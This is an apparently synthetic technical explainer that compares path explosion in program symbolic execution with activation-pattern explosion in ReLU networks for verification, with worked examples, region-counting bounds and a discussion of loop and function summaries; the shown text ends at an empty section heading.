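# Activation-pattern explosion in ReLU networks compared with path explosion in programs

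## How a ReLU network becomes a program with one branch per neuron

Path explosion happens when the number of paths through a program grows beyond what an analysis tool can explore one by one. Activation-pattern explosion is the corresponding problem in neural networks built from the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Each neuron either passes on a positive number or outputs zero, so n neurons allow up to 2^n combinations. The two problems are closely related because a mechanical procedure can rewrite any ReLU network as a program with one if-statement per neuron. Software researchers have worked on path explosion for decades, and some of their techniques carry over to networks while others fail. Which ones carry over depends on the kind of program the rewriting produces.

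### Symbolic execution

An ordinary test runs a program on particular inputs and follows a single path through the code. Symbolic execution, which dates from the mid-1970s, covers many inputs at once. King, one of its originators, proposed running a program on symbols instead of specific constants, so that its variables hold formulas over those symbols.

*A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018) describes what a symbolic execution engine keeps for each path: the next statement to run, a store that maps every variable to its current formula, and a path condition, which is the conjunction of branch conditions an input must satisfy to follow that path. The path condition starts as "true". An assignment updates the store. An if-statement with condition e forks the run into two copies, adding e to one copy's path condition and "not e" to the other's. A constraint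 solver, which either finds values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist, then checks both copies, and the engine drops any copy whose path condition has no solution. A path is feasible if at least one allowed input follows it.

A small program from the University of Maryland's *Symbolic Execution* (2026), a set of lecture slides, has three branches. Its inputs are the symbols α, β and γ:

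```
x = 0;  y = 0;  z = 0
if α ≠ 0:
    x = -2
if β < 5:
    if α = 0 and γ ≠ 0:
        y = 1
    z = 2
assert x + y + z ≠ 3
```

The first if-statement forks the run. In the copy with α ≠ 0, x becomes −2 and the second if-statement forks the run again. If β ≥ 5, the path ends after two decisions with a sum of −2. If β < 5, the run reaches the third if-statement, whose condition requires α = 0. That contradicts the path condition, so the solver finds no solution and the engine continues only with the copy that skips `y = 1`, where the sum is 0.

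The copy with α = 0 ends in three ways: β ≥ 5 gives 0, β < 5 with γ = 0 gives 2, and β < 5 with γ ≠ 0 gives 3, which violates the assertion. Solving the last path condition gives a concrete failing test, such as α = 0, β = 0, γ = 1. Five of the code's six paths are feasible, and every possible input follows one of those five.

Three branches cause no difficulty, but thirty in a row with unrelated conditions give more than a billion paths. According to *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing*, a review article, the number of paths is usually exponential in the number of branches in the code. Baldoni and colleagues name loops and function calls as the main sources of path explosion. A loop that tests a new symbolic input on every iteration forks each time, so the number of paths has no bound.

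This problem is somewhat milder in real programs. The same article reports experiments on medium-sized applications in which less than 42% of the executed statements depended on the symbolic input, and often less than 20% of the symbolic branches had two feasible sides. The outcome of one branch often determines the outcome of another. Teaching slides from the University of Toronto contain a function that sets y to 2x if x is positive and to x otherwise, then adds one to y if y ≥ 0, then tests whether xy > 0. Three tests could produce eight paths, but only three are feasible here, one each for positive, zero and negative x.

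### ReLU networks and the questions verifiers ask of them

A feed-forward network sends numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, and the neuron outputs ReLU of it. With x as the input vector, W as a layer's matrix of weights and b as its vector of biases, layer i computes

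z_i = W_i h_(i−1) + b_i,  h_i = ReLU(z_i),  h_0 = x,

and the last layer normally leaves out the ReLU. Training determines the weights, and verification begins after training has finished, so every W and b is a known constant.

A neuron's phase is active if its pre-activation is positive and inactive otherwise. An input's activation pattern is the list of the phases of all ReLU neurons for that input.

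A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. Any allowed input that leads to a forbidden output is a counterexample, and the network satisfies the property if no counterexample exists. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write the property as an implication, "if x lies in D_in then f(x) lies in D_out", so the forbidden set is everything outside D_out. The best-known such property is adversarial robustness, which requires every input within distance ε of a given input c to receive the same class as c.

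Verifying a ReLU network is easier than verifying software in one respect. Manino and colleagues note that software verification is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm settles every case, whereas such algorithms do exist for ReLU networks. However, *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver of that name, classifies verifying even simple properties of these networks as NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The simplest method, described in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), fixes each of the n neurons as active or inactive, solves the resulting linear problem, and repeats this for up to 2^n combinations. That paper's test case is a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, made of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Checking just one of these networks this way could require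 solving 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, linear problems.

### The translation

Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, translate a network by emitting the same short piece of code for every neuron. A loop computes the weighted sum, the next line adds the bias, and an if-statement stores the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The loop iterates once per neuron in the previous layer. Because that number is fixed in advance, one long assignment could replace the loop, and only the if-statement can fork a symbolic run.

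Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, give the translation as a set of rules. The weighted sums of a layer become an assignment, ReLU becomes a case distinction, and consecutive layers become consecutive blocks of code. The case distinction for a layer of n neurons can be written as a single statement with 2^n branches, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons, or as n if-statements with two branches each. The second program is exponentially shorter but has the same number of paths, so a short program may still take a lot of computation to analyze.

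Not every program can be translated into a ReLU network. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) finds that an if-statement fits into a ReLU network only if its two branches give the same result wherever the condition switches between true and false. ReLU meets this requirement, since both of its branches give 0 at x = 0. The Maryland program does not, because its variable x jumps from 0 to −2. Programs translated from ReLU networks are therefore a narrow class, with linear assignments, linear tests and no jumps in the output.

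Because the branches agree at zero, a neuron with pre-activation zero can be assigned to either phase or both, and conventions differ. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) counts such a neuron as both active and inactive. The neuron is active in Schlüter and Nolte's execution tree and inactive under the definition of phase above. The network's output is the same under all three conventions, but published pattern counts can differ slightly depending on which one is used.

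### A network with seven neurons

Schlüter and Nolte also supply an example small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, four neurons in the first layer, three in the second, and one output. With the variables renamed, its program is:

```
h1 =  a + 2b        (u)
h2 =  a - 2b        (v)
h3 = -a - 2b        (-u)
h4 = -a + 2b        (-v)
if h1 ≤ 0: h1 = 0
if h2 ≤ 0: h2 = 0
if h3 ≤ 0: h3 = 0
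if h4 ≤ 0: h4 = 0
p = h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 - 2
q = h1 - 6
r = h4 - 6
if p ≤ 0: p = 0
if q ≤ 0: q = 0
if r ≤ 0: r = 0
return -p + 3q + 3r
```

The first layer computes the pre-activations u = a + 2b, v = a − 2b and their negatives. The second layer's pre-activations are p, which is the sum of the first layer's four outputs minus 2, q = ReLU(u) − 6 and r = ReLU(−v) − 6. The network's output is −ReLU(p) + 3 ReLU(q) + 3 ReLU(r). This example is sparser than most trained networks because q and r each depend on only one of the four first-layer neurons.

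The table shows how the input a = 3, b = 2 passes through the seven if-statements in order, and which inequality each one adds to the path condition.

| Neuron | Pre-activation on this path | Value at (3, 2) | Phase | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | a + 2b | 7 | active | a + 2b > 0 |
| v | a − 2b | −1 | inactive | a − 2b ≤ 0 |
| −u | −a − 2b | −7 | inactive | −a − 2b ≤ 0 |
| −v | −a + 2b | 1 | active | −a + 2b > 0 |
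| p | 4b − 2 | 6 | active | 4b − 2 > 0 |
| q | a + 2b − 6 | 1 | active | a + 2b − 6 > 0 |
| r | −a + 2b − 6 | −5 | inactive | −a + 2b − 6 ≤ 0 |

The output is −6 + 3·1 + 0 = −3. With 1 for active and 0 for inactive, the activation pattern is 1001110.

For p, the program tests the sum of four variables minus 2. On this path, two of the variables are zero and the other two equal u and −v, so the tested value is (a + 2b) + (−a + 2b) − 2 = 4b − 2. For an input with u and v both positive, the same line of code tests 2a − 2 instead. The condition on a and b in a second-layer if-statement therefore depends on which branches the program took in the first layer.

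Four of the seven inequalities turn out to be redundant. If a + 2b exceeds 6 it certainly exceeds 0, which settles u and −u. The conditions on v and −v are nearly the same statement, and the stricter one, −a + 2b > 0, is enough. Adding that to a + 2b > 6 gives 4b > 6, which settles p. What remains is

a + 2b > 6 and 0 < 2b − a ≤ 6,

a strip of the plane cut off at one end. Every input in it has the pattern 1001110, and for every one of them the output is −(4b − 2) + 3(a + 2b − 6) = 3a + 2b − 16. The set of inputs that produce one activation pattern is an activation region, and on it the network always reduces to a single affine function, that is, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

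Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, prove this for ReLU networks in general. Their symbolic engine carries the part of the network still to run, one affine function from the inputs to the current values, and the path condition. A layer's weighted sums combine with the function already in hand by matrix multiplication:

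W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

At a ReLU, the active branch leaves the function alone and the inactive branch sets one row of it to zero. Either way the path condition gains one linear inequality in the original inputs. The store never needs more than one matrix and one vector, however deep the network, whereas the formulas in an ordinary program can grow with every statement and may involve products or remainders that solvers handle badly. The path conditions also divide up the input space completely, so each input satisfies exactly one of them. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) writes the phases of layer i as a diagonal matrix A_i with ones for active neurons and zeros for inactive ones. In that notation the output of a network with L layers on one activation region is

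W_L A_(L−1) W_(L−1) … A_1 W_1 x + constant,

and choosing an activation pattern means choosing the A matrices.

A verifier can use a path condition to search a whole activation region for violations. Suppose that in the example a and b must each lie between 0 and 4, and positive outputs are forbidden. The input (3, 2) passes, with an output of −3. To check the other allowed inputs on the same path, the verifier gives a solver the path condition of (3, 2), the four bounds on a and b, and the inequality 3a + 2b − 16 > 0. These constraints are all linear, so linear programming can efficiently decide whether they have a solution. One solution is a = 4, b = 3, where the network outputs 2. Testing only (3, 2) misses this violation, even though both inputs follow the same path. If there were no solution, the verifier could rule out violations in this region and move on to the next, so the total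 work would depend on the number of regions.

Some activation patterns can be ignored because no input produces them. The simplest case appears in *Neural Network Verification with DSE* by Böing, Howar and colleagues (DSE is dynamic symbolic execution, in which runs on concrete inputs guide the symbolic ones). It is a network with one input and two ReLU neurons, with weights w and −w, which can never both be active. The running example contains two such pairs, u with −u and v with −v, and most of its 2^7 = 128 patterns are infeasible.

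### What a technique assumes about branches

The terms of the two fields now line up as follows.

| Program | ReLU network |
|---|---|
| if-statement | neuron |
| branch taken | phase |
| path | activation pattern |
| path condition | system of linear inequalities in the inputs, one per neuron |
| feasible path | pattern whose activation region contains an allowed input |
| failed assertion | output in the forbidden set |

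The translation is exact in real arithmetic, so symbolic execution gives correct answers on a translated network. Whether a technique against path explosion can speed up symbolic execution here depends on which regularities in the branches of ordinary programs the technique exploits. A translated network has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input. All of its paths have the same length, with one decision per neuron, whereas the Maryland program had paths of two and three decisions. Beyond the first layer, each branch condition usually depends on nearly every branch in earlier layers.

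## Estimating how many activation patterns a network has

Checking a network one activation region at a time is practical only if it has few enough feasible patterns. Let N be the number of ReLU neurons and n the number of inputs.

A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N activation patterns, because its tree of paths always ends after N decisions. A program with an input-dependent loop has no such bound. But this crude bound, which is 2^300 for an ACAS Xu network, is too large to help in planning a computation. Geometry gives much better estimates, which depend heavily on the input dimension n.

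### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the n inputs plus a constant. The inputs that make it zero form a hyperplane, which is a point if n = 1, a line if n = 2 and a plane if n = 3. The neuron is active on one side and inactive on the other. N neurons therefore cut the input space along N hyperplanes, and the pieces are the activation regions.

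Let R(N, n) be the number of pieces when the hyperplanes are in general position. In the plane this means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet in a point, which is what random weights and biases produce. Suppose N − 1 hyperplanes are in place and one more arrives. The new hyperplane is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the old ones cut it into R(N − 1, n − 1) parts. Each part splits one existing region in two, so

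R(N, n) = R(N − 1, n) + R(N − 1, n − 1), with R(0, n) = R(N, 0) = 1.

In the plane, a seventh line crosses the other six, which divide it into seven segments, and each segment adds a region. Starting from no lines at all, the count runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16, 22, 29. The general solution is

R(N, n) = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N neurons. Parallel hyperplanes or extra coincidences can only lower the count, so the formula is an upper bound for every network with one hidden layer.

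*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives the two limits that matter in practice. If N is much larger than n, the sum is close to N^n/n!, which is polynomial in the number of neurons. If N is at most n, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^N, so the geometry rules out no activation patterns.

### The seven-neuron example

The example network from Schlüter and Nolte has 128 sign combinations, and seven lines in the plane make at most 29 regions. Its seven neurons sit in two layers, however, so its regions need a separate count. The four first-layer neurons, u = a + 2b, v = a − 2b and their negatives, share two lines, u = 0 and v = 0, which divide the plane into four parts. Inside each part the first-layer phases are constant, so the second-layer neurons p, q and r switch along straight lines:

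| First-layer case | p switches at | q switches at | r switches at | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u > 0, v > 0 | a = 1 | a + 2b = 6 | never | 3 |
| u > 0, v < 0 | b = 1/2 | a + 2b = 6 | −a + 2b = 6 | 5 |
| u < 0, v > 0 | b = −1/2 | never | never | 2 |
| u < 0, v < 0 | a = −1 | never | −a + 2b = 6 | 3 |

The second row contains the input (3, 2) from the worked path. In that row, the lines for q and r cross at (0, 3) and make four pieces, and the line for p cuts off a small triangle at the origin to make a fifth. The total is 13, the same as the number of leaves in Schlüter and Nolte's execution tree after they remove the infeasible paths.

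This count leaves out inputs that lie exactly on a boundary. If a neuron with pre-activation zero counts as inactive, an input with u = 0 makes both u and −u inactive, which happens in none of the 13 regions. Such inputs add 11 patterns, each belonging to a piece of a line or a single point, and bring the total to 24. *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) counts zero as active, which also gives 24 here. A verifier can ignore the extra 11 patterns if the 13 path conditions use ≤ and ≥ instead of strict inequalities, because every boundary input also lies on the edge of a full-dimensional region and the network is continuous.

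A linear region is a largest connected piece of the input space on which the network computes one affine function, and it may contain several activation regions. In the example, p, q and r are all inactive around the origin, so the output there is 0 in every first-layer case. Four activation regions therefore merge into one linear region, giving 10 linear regions compared with 13 activation regions. Hanin and Rolnick prove that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions. For almost all weights the two numbers are close, but they can differ when a whole layer outputs zero, as happens here.

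### Bent hyperplanes and the worst case

In the table, the boundary of p consists of pieces of four lines, which form a rectangle with corners at (±1, ±1/2). Every corner lies on one of the first-layer lines u = 0 and v = 0. Crossing such a line changes which first-layer outputs p receives, so the boundary changes direction there. A boundary of this kind is usually called a bent hyperplane. Hanin and Rolnick show that, for almost all weights, it can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

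A network can have more regions than the one-layer formula gives, because the boundaries of neurons in later layers can bend. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The first layer's three lines make seven regions. A straight fourth line could cross at most four of them, for a total of 11, but the bent boundary of the fourth neuron crosses six, for a total of 13.

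Repeated over many layers, this effect makes the worst case exponential in depth. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, explain it with triangle waves. In the symmetric case, two neurons compute

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and returns to 0 at x = 1. Feeding the output of T into a second copy of T gives two triangles, and a third copy gives four. L layers with two neurons each therefore have 2^L regions between 0 and 1, while the same 2L neurons in a single layer have at most 2L + 1. For L = 20 that is 1,048,576 regions against 41.

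Montúfar and colleagues carried the folding idea over to several inputs in 2014. In the form given by *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026), their result is that the largest possible number of linear regions for L hidden layers of w neurons grows at least in proportion to

(w/n)^((L−1)n) · w^n.

Bent hyperplanes are straight inside each region of the earlier layers, so a layer of w neurons can cut each region into at most R(w, n) pieces, and L layers give at most R(w, n)^L regions. For three layers of 32 neurons and two inputs, this upper bound is 529^3, or about 148 million, and Montúfar's expression gives about 67 million, up to a constant factor. The one-layer formula gives 4,657 for the same 96 neurons.

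### Typical networks

Hanin and Rolnick's 2019 theorem concerns the average over random weights and biases. It applies to feed-forward ReLU networks with one output in which no two connections share a weight, under four conditions:

1. The weights have a joint probability density.
2. Any group of biases has a density too, given all the weights and the other biases.
3. Gradients stay moderate. For some constant C_grad, the average of ‖∇z(x)‖^m is at most C_grad^m for every neuron's pre-activation z, every input x and every m ≥ 1.
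4. Biases are spread out. For some constant C_bias, the density of any k biases, given everything else, is at most C_bias^k.

Then there are constants T and δ₀, depending on C_grad and C_bias, such that for every cube with sides longer than δ₀ the average number of activation regions that meet the cube, divided by its volume, is at most

(TN)^n / n! if N ≥ n, and 2^N if N ≤ n.

The bound depends on depth only through T, if at all. For the whole input space, Hanin and Rolnick give a heuristic argument, but no proof, that the average number of activation patterns is about N^n/n!, the same as for a single layer.

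In the simplest case, a network with one input, the regions are intervals, and an interval ends where some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. A random bias shifts the graph of the pre-activation up or down. The graph crosses zero many times only if it swings over a wide range, which takes steep slopes, or if the bias happens to place zero inside a narrow band of oscillation. The triangle-wave network has slopes that double with every layer and biases set at exactly half the height of the wave. Random networks rarely have either feature, so each neuron's pre-activation crosses zero a roughly constant number of times per unit of length, whichever layer the neuron is in. With n inputs, corners of regions form where n boundaries meet, and there are about N^n/n! ways to choose n of the N neurons.

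The theorem has limits that matter for verification. It bounds an average, so a particular network may have far more regions. The cube must be larger than δ₀, so the theorem does not cover the very small boxes typical of robustness queries. It also does not cover convolutional networks, because they reuse the same weights in many places, although Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them. The theorem allows correlated weights, so it could apply to trained networks, but C_grad and C_bias are not guaranteed to stay small during training.

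Hanin and Rolnick therefore tested trained networks. In one experiment, they trained networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons for 2,000 epochs to memorize random labels on random points, a task for which more regions should help. The predicted count was 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, while the worst case for this architecture is in the tens of millions. The networks started close to the prediction. The count rose during training, except on the hardest task, which the networks failed to learn at all. It rose more when there was more to memorize, but it stayed within a small constant factor of its initial value at every learning rate they tried.

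They also trained networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, but counted regions only along lines and two-dimensional planes through the input space. Along a line, where the effective input dimension is 1, a 96-neuron network had roughly the predicted 96 regions. These results support the theory but do not mean that an MNIST network has few regions in total.

Later work mostly agrees. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, shows one shallow and one deep random network with 114 and 110 pieces. Gaines and Bi enumerated every region of networks they had trained to separate three clusters of points. The averages for four inputs and layers of 16 neurons can be set beside the one-layer formula:

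| Hidden layers | N | 2^N | One-layer formula | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 65,536 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 32 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 41,449 | 42,243 |
| 3 | 48 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 213,053 | about 223,000 |
| 4 | 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 679,121 | about 624,000 |

Individual networks varied, with a standard deviation of about 72,000 regions for three layers. Very narrow networks had far fewer regions than the formula predicts. Four layers of four neurons averaged 448 regions, compared with 2,517 for 16 neurons in one layer. The formula seems to be a good first estimate for wider networks, even though it is no longer a bound.

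The exceptions are networks designed to have many regions. Milkert and colleagues restrict the weights so that every layer must compute a triangle, which gives a network of depth d exactly 2^d regions and keeps them throughout the restricted phase of training. This reduced the error by orders of magnitude on simple one-dimensional functions, but on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, the final accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. They also explain that ordinary training rarely adds regions because gradient descent cannot increase the count directly. If a neuron's pre-activation never crosses zero, a tiny change to the weights usually does not make it cross.

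In experiments by Humayun and colleagues, the number of regions near the training data, where most robustness queries are located, drops sharply late in training while adversarial robustness improves. Patel and Montúfar (2024) discuss these experiments and ran similar ones in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. If this drop is common, the regions around real inputs should be easier to enumerate in long-trained networks than the average-case formula suggests.

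### Why the number of inputs matters most

The polynomial N^n/n! has the number of inputs as its exponent. With 96 neurons in one layer, the exact formula gives:

| Inputs | Regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97 |
| 2 | 4,657 |
| 5 | 6.5 × 10^7 |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10^13 |
| 784 | 2^96, or about 7.9 × 10^28 |

A network that reads MNIST images has more inputs than this layer has neurons, so the formula gives a result no better than the crude bound. Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs. Its 300 neurons sit in several layers, but if the one-layer formula is roughly right, the whole input space contains about 2 × 10^10 regions instead of 2 × 10^90. A tool that solved a thousand linear programs per second would need about eight months for that many, which is slow but conceivable.

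Complete enumeration is infeasible even with a moderate number of inputs. Gaines and Bi tried to enumerate the regions of a network with eight inputs and 128 neurons, trained on California house prices, and stopped after 8 million. The one-layer formula gives about 1.5 trillion regions for these numbers of inputs and neurons.

A verification query usually covers only part of the input space, which can greatly reduce the number of possible patterns. A neuron is stable if it has the same phase for every allowed input, and unstable otherwise. Only unstable neurons can change phase, so k of them allow at most 2^k patterns, however large N is. The running example has 13 regions over the whole plane. If a and b must lie between 0 and 4, then u and −u are stable except at the single input (0, 0), and 7 regions remain. If both inputs must lie within 0.5 of (3, 2), only v, −v and q are unstable, and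 there are 3 regions. Within 0.25 of (3, 2), every neuron is stable and there is one region, so a single linear program can decide any query with a linear condition on the output.

The same applies to image networks. If a small ε leaves 15 of the 96 neurons unstable, there are at most 2^15 = 32,768 patterns, even with 784 inputs. Fixing most of the inputs at concrete values also restricts a query, because it lowers n itself. Schlüter and Nolte note that earlier symbolic tools for neural networks kept the number of paths manageable this way. If only two pixels of an image may vary, the query covers a two-dimensional slice, and a pattern count near N²/2 is a reasonable guess.

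### Counting exactly

One can count the regions exactly by exploring them as a graph. Gaines and Bi start from the activation pattern of any input. For each neuron, they solve a linear program to test whether that neuron's inequality forms part of the region's boundary. If it does, flipping the neuron's phase gives a neighboring region, which they add to the queue unless the search has already found it. This takes N linear programs per region. They also prove that a region has at most 2n neighbors on average, at any width or depth.

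The search assumes that no two neurons share a boundary, which holds for almost all weights but fails in the running example. Crossing the line a + 2b = 0 changes the phases of u and −u together, so no single flip reaches the other side. A search starting from (3, 2) would find only the 5 regions in that point's first-layer case and miss the other 8.

No method is likely to be fast on every network. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that exact counting is #P-hard, even with one hidden layer. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The result is compatible with the simple formula for R(N, n) because the hyperplanes in their hard cases are not in general position. They all pass through the origin and encode a graph, and each region corresponds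 to one way of directing the graph's edges without creating a cycle.

Stargalla and colleagues also found six definitions of a region in the literature and showed that exact counting is computationally hard under all of them. The table gives the count under each definition for the running example and for a six-neuron network from their paper.

| Name | What counts as one region | Running example | Six-neuron network |
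|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with one activation pattern, boundary patterns included | 24 | 7 |
| Proper activation region | the same, but only if full-dimensional | 13 | 5 |
| Convex region | one piece of the smallest division into convex polyhedra that meet face to face, with one affine function on each | 10 | 4 |
| Open connected region | a largest open connected set with one affine function | 10 | 3 |
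| Closed connected region | a largest closed connected full-dimensional set with one affine function | 10 | 3 |
| Affine region | a largest full-dimensional set with one affine function, connected or not | 10 | 3 |

The count in each row is at most the count in the row above. For a verifier that enumerates patterns, the relevant count is the number of proper activation regions, which Gaines and Bi report. Papers on the expressive power of networks often use the definitions further down. For example, Montúfar and colleagues (2014) counted closed connected regions. A lower bound on the number of those regions is also a lower bound on the number of activation regions, but an upper bound may be smaller than the number of activation regions.

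Even an approximate count can be hard to compute. For networks with n inputs and three or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate between R/2^n and R, where R is the true number of regions. The proof turns a logical formula with n variables into a network with n inputs. If the formula has no solution, the network outputs zero everywhere and has one region. If it has a solution, the network has at least 2^n + 1 regions, so even an estimate this rough would reveal whether a solution exists. For two hidden layers, they prove a slightly weaker result of the same kind.

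These approximation results cover only the last four definitions in the table. The proofs rely on it being hard to decide whether a network has more than one region. For activation regions this is trivial, because there is more than one whenever any first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight. It is still an open question whether a fast algorithm can approximate the number of activation regions, even for a single hidden layer.

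## Techniques that assume loops, calls or paths of different lengths

Many techniques against path explosion analyze a piece of code once and reuse the result each time the program runs that code again. Such a technique can help with a network only if the network's code repeats something worth reusing, and a feed-forward network's code almost never does.

### Loops

Godefroid and Luchaup, in *Automatic Partial Loop Summarization in Dynamic Test Generation* (2011), show how a short loop can defeat symbolic execution. The input to their program is an integer x, whose initial value is x₀:

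```
c = 0;  p = 0
while x > 0:
    if c = 50: error 1
    c = c + 1
    p = p + c
    x = x - 1
if c = 30: error 2
```

Every positive x₀ gives a different number of iterations and therefore a different path, so an unbounded input gives infinitely many paths. The errors are hard to find because c depends on x₀ only through the number of iterations. On any single path c is a concrete number, so the engine adds no condition on c to the path condition. The path condition from a run with x₀ = 10 therefore doesn't help the solver find that x₀ = 30 triggers error 2.

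The simplest remedy is loop bounding, in which the engine abandons a path after a fixed number of iterations. A limit of 20 leaves only 21 complete paths here, but the engine then misses both errors, because error 2 occurs only when x₀ = 30 and error 1 only when x₀ is at least 51. SAGE, a Microsoft testing tool, limits the number of constraints that any one branch can generate, and Godefroid and Luchaup acknowledge that this may cause it to miss bugs.

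A loop invariant is a statement that holds every time the program reaches a given point in the loop. In this program, c + x = x₀ holds at the start of every iteration. The loop ends when x = 0, so c = x₀ at the end. Godefroid and Luchaup use this to build a loop summary, a formula that replaces the loop: if x₀ > 0 beforehand, then x = 0 and c = x₀ afterwards. The last condition becomes x₀ = 30, which a solver can handle directly. Similar reasoning inside the loop gives x₀ = 51 for error 1. The search finishes after four tests, with x₀ equal to 10, 51, 30 and 0.

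The method finds such invariants only for induction variables, which change by the same nonzero amount in every iteration. The summary leaves out p because p grows by a different amount each time.

Other methods make the number of iterations, or trip count, a symbol in its own right. Saxena, Poosankam and colleagues (2009) link trip counts to known features of the input format, such as the length of a field. Strejček and Trtík (2011), in *Abstracting Path Conditions*, use a separate counter for each route through the loop body. Their example counts the ones in an array A of length n, and amounts to this:

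```
i = 0;  k = 3
while i < n:
    if A[i] = 1: k = k + 1
    i = i + 1
if k > 12: target
```

The loop has 2^n paths, since each array element may or may not be 1. Let κ₁ be the number of iterations in which the element is 1 and κ₂ the number in which it is not. After the loop, i = κ₁ + κ₂ and k = 3 + κ₁ regardless of the order of the ones, so two counters replace the 2^n paths. The program reaches the target only if the array contains at least ten ones. When no such formula exists for a variable, Strejček and Trtík mark the variable as unknown and drop every test that involves it. The resulting condition is necessary for reaching the target, but it may not be sufficient.

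### Function calls

Godefroid, in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* (2007), applies the same idea to functions. One of the examples is:

```
is_positive(x):
    if x > 0: return 1
    return 0

top(y, z):
    a = is_positive(y)
    b = is_positive(z)
    if a and b: ...
```

The engine explores `is_positive` once and records the summary

(x > 0 and ret = 1) or (x ≤ 0 and ret = 0),

where ret is the returned value. It then inserts this formula at both calls, with y or z in place of x.

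The savings are larger when a function has many paths. If ten functions run one after another and each has ten paths, the program can have 10^10 paths. Godefroid proves that with summaries, the number of runs is at most the number of functions times the largest number of paths in any one function, so this program needs at most 100 runs. In an experiment on parsing code from oSIP, an open-source library for internet telephony, the number of runs grew linearly with the size of the input packet.

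Function summaries shift part of the work to the solver. A summary has one case for each path through the function, and in the worst case the solver's time is exponential in the number of cases. The solver is often much faster than that because it has to find only one combination of cases that works, whereas plain symbolic execution tries them all.

### Why these techniques find nothing to reuse in a network

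The code for a neuron with ten inputs contains a loop:

```
val = b
for j = 1 to 10:
    val = val + w[j] * h[j]
if val > 0: out = val
else: out = 0
```

This loop never forks because it always runs ten times. Its counter, j, is an induction variable, but its final value is already known. Each iteration adds a different weight times a different input to val, so val is not an induction variable. A loop summary would have to contain the full weighted sum, which unrolling the loop already produces.

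A layer is often written as an outer loop over its neurons, and that loop does have a branch in its body. Like the array-counting program, it has 2^n paths for n neurons. Path counters work for the array because every 1 has the same effect on k, but neurons can have different effects on the output. In the running example, the output is −ReLU(p) + 3 ReLU(q) + 3 ReLU(r). If exactly two second-layer neurons are active, this may equal −p + 3q or −p + 3r, and the count does not determine which. A summary based on counts would have to mark the output as unknown.

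Function summaries face a similar problem. If a function consists of one neuron together with its weights, the network calls it once on every path, and there is no second call that could reuse the summary. One could instead treat ReLU itself as the function, since a network with N neurons calls it N times. Its summary,

(x > 0 and ret = x) or (x ≤ 0 and ret = 0),

is almost the same as the one for `is_positive`, and an engine can correctly insert it at every call. This reduces the number of runs to a handful. However, the solver now receives a formula with N two-way choices, which is the original verification problem in another form. Summaries save the most when a function has many internal paths and its caller needs only a little information about the result. ReLU has two paths, and the next layer uses the exact value it returns.

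### Convolution

Convolutional networks come closest to having a repeated function. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions of its input. Manino and colleagues treat a simplified one-dimensional version as an ordinary affine layer whose matrix is mostly zeros, but one can also view the layer as calling the same function at every position.

Take five inputs and a filter that subtracts each input from the one before it:

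h_i = ReLU(x_i − x_(i+1)), for i = 1, 2, 3, 4.

The four neurons share a summary, so the engine can derive the formula once and reuse it. Reusing the summary does not reduce the number of patterns. A sequence of five numbers can rise or fall independently at each of its four steps, so all 2^4 = 16 patterns are feasible.

A summary of several neurons can save more. Suppose the layer also has the opposite filter, ReLU(x_(i+1) − x_i), which gives it eight neurons and 256 combinations of phases. The two filters cannot both be active at the same position. An engine can prove this once and reuse the proof at the other three positions, which brings the count back to 16, apart from ties between neighboring inputs.

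Sharing weights can therefore help rule out impossible combinations within a small patch of the input, but the number of remaining combinations still multiplies from one position to the next. A 3 × 3 filter fits into a 28 × 28 MNIST image at 676 positions, so a single filter creates 676 neurons. A fact can also be reused across positions only if it follows from the weights alone. If a neuron is stable because the allowed pixel values in one corner of the image are all dark, the same filter may be unstable elsewhere.

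### What the missing loops make easier

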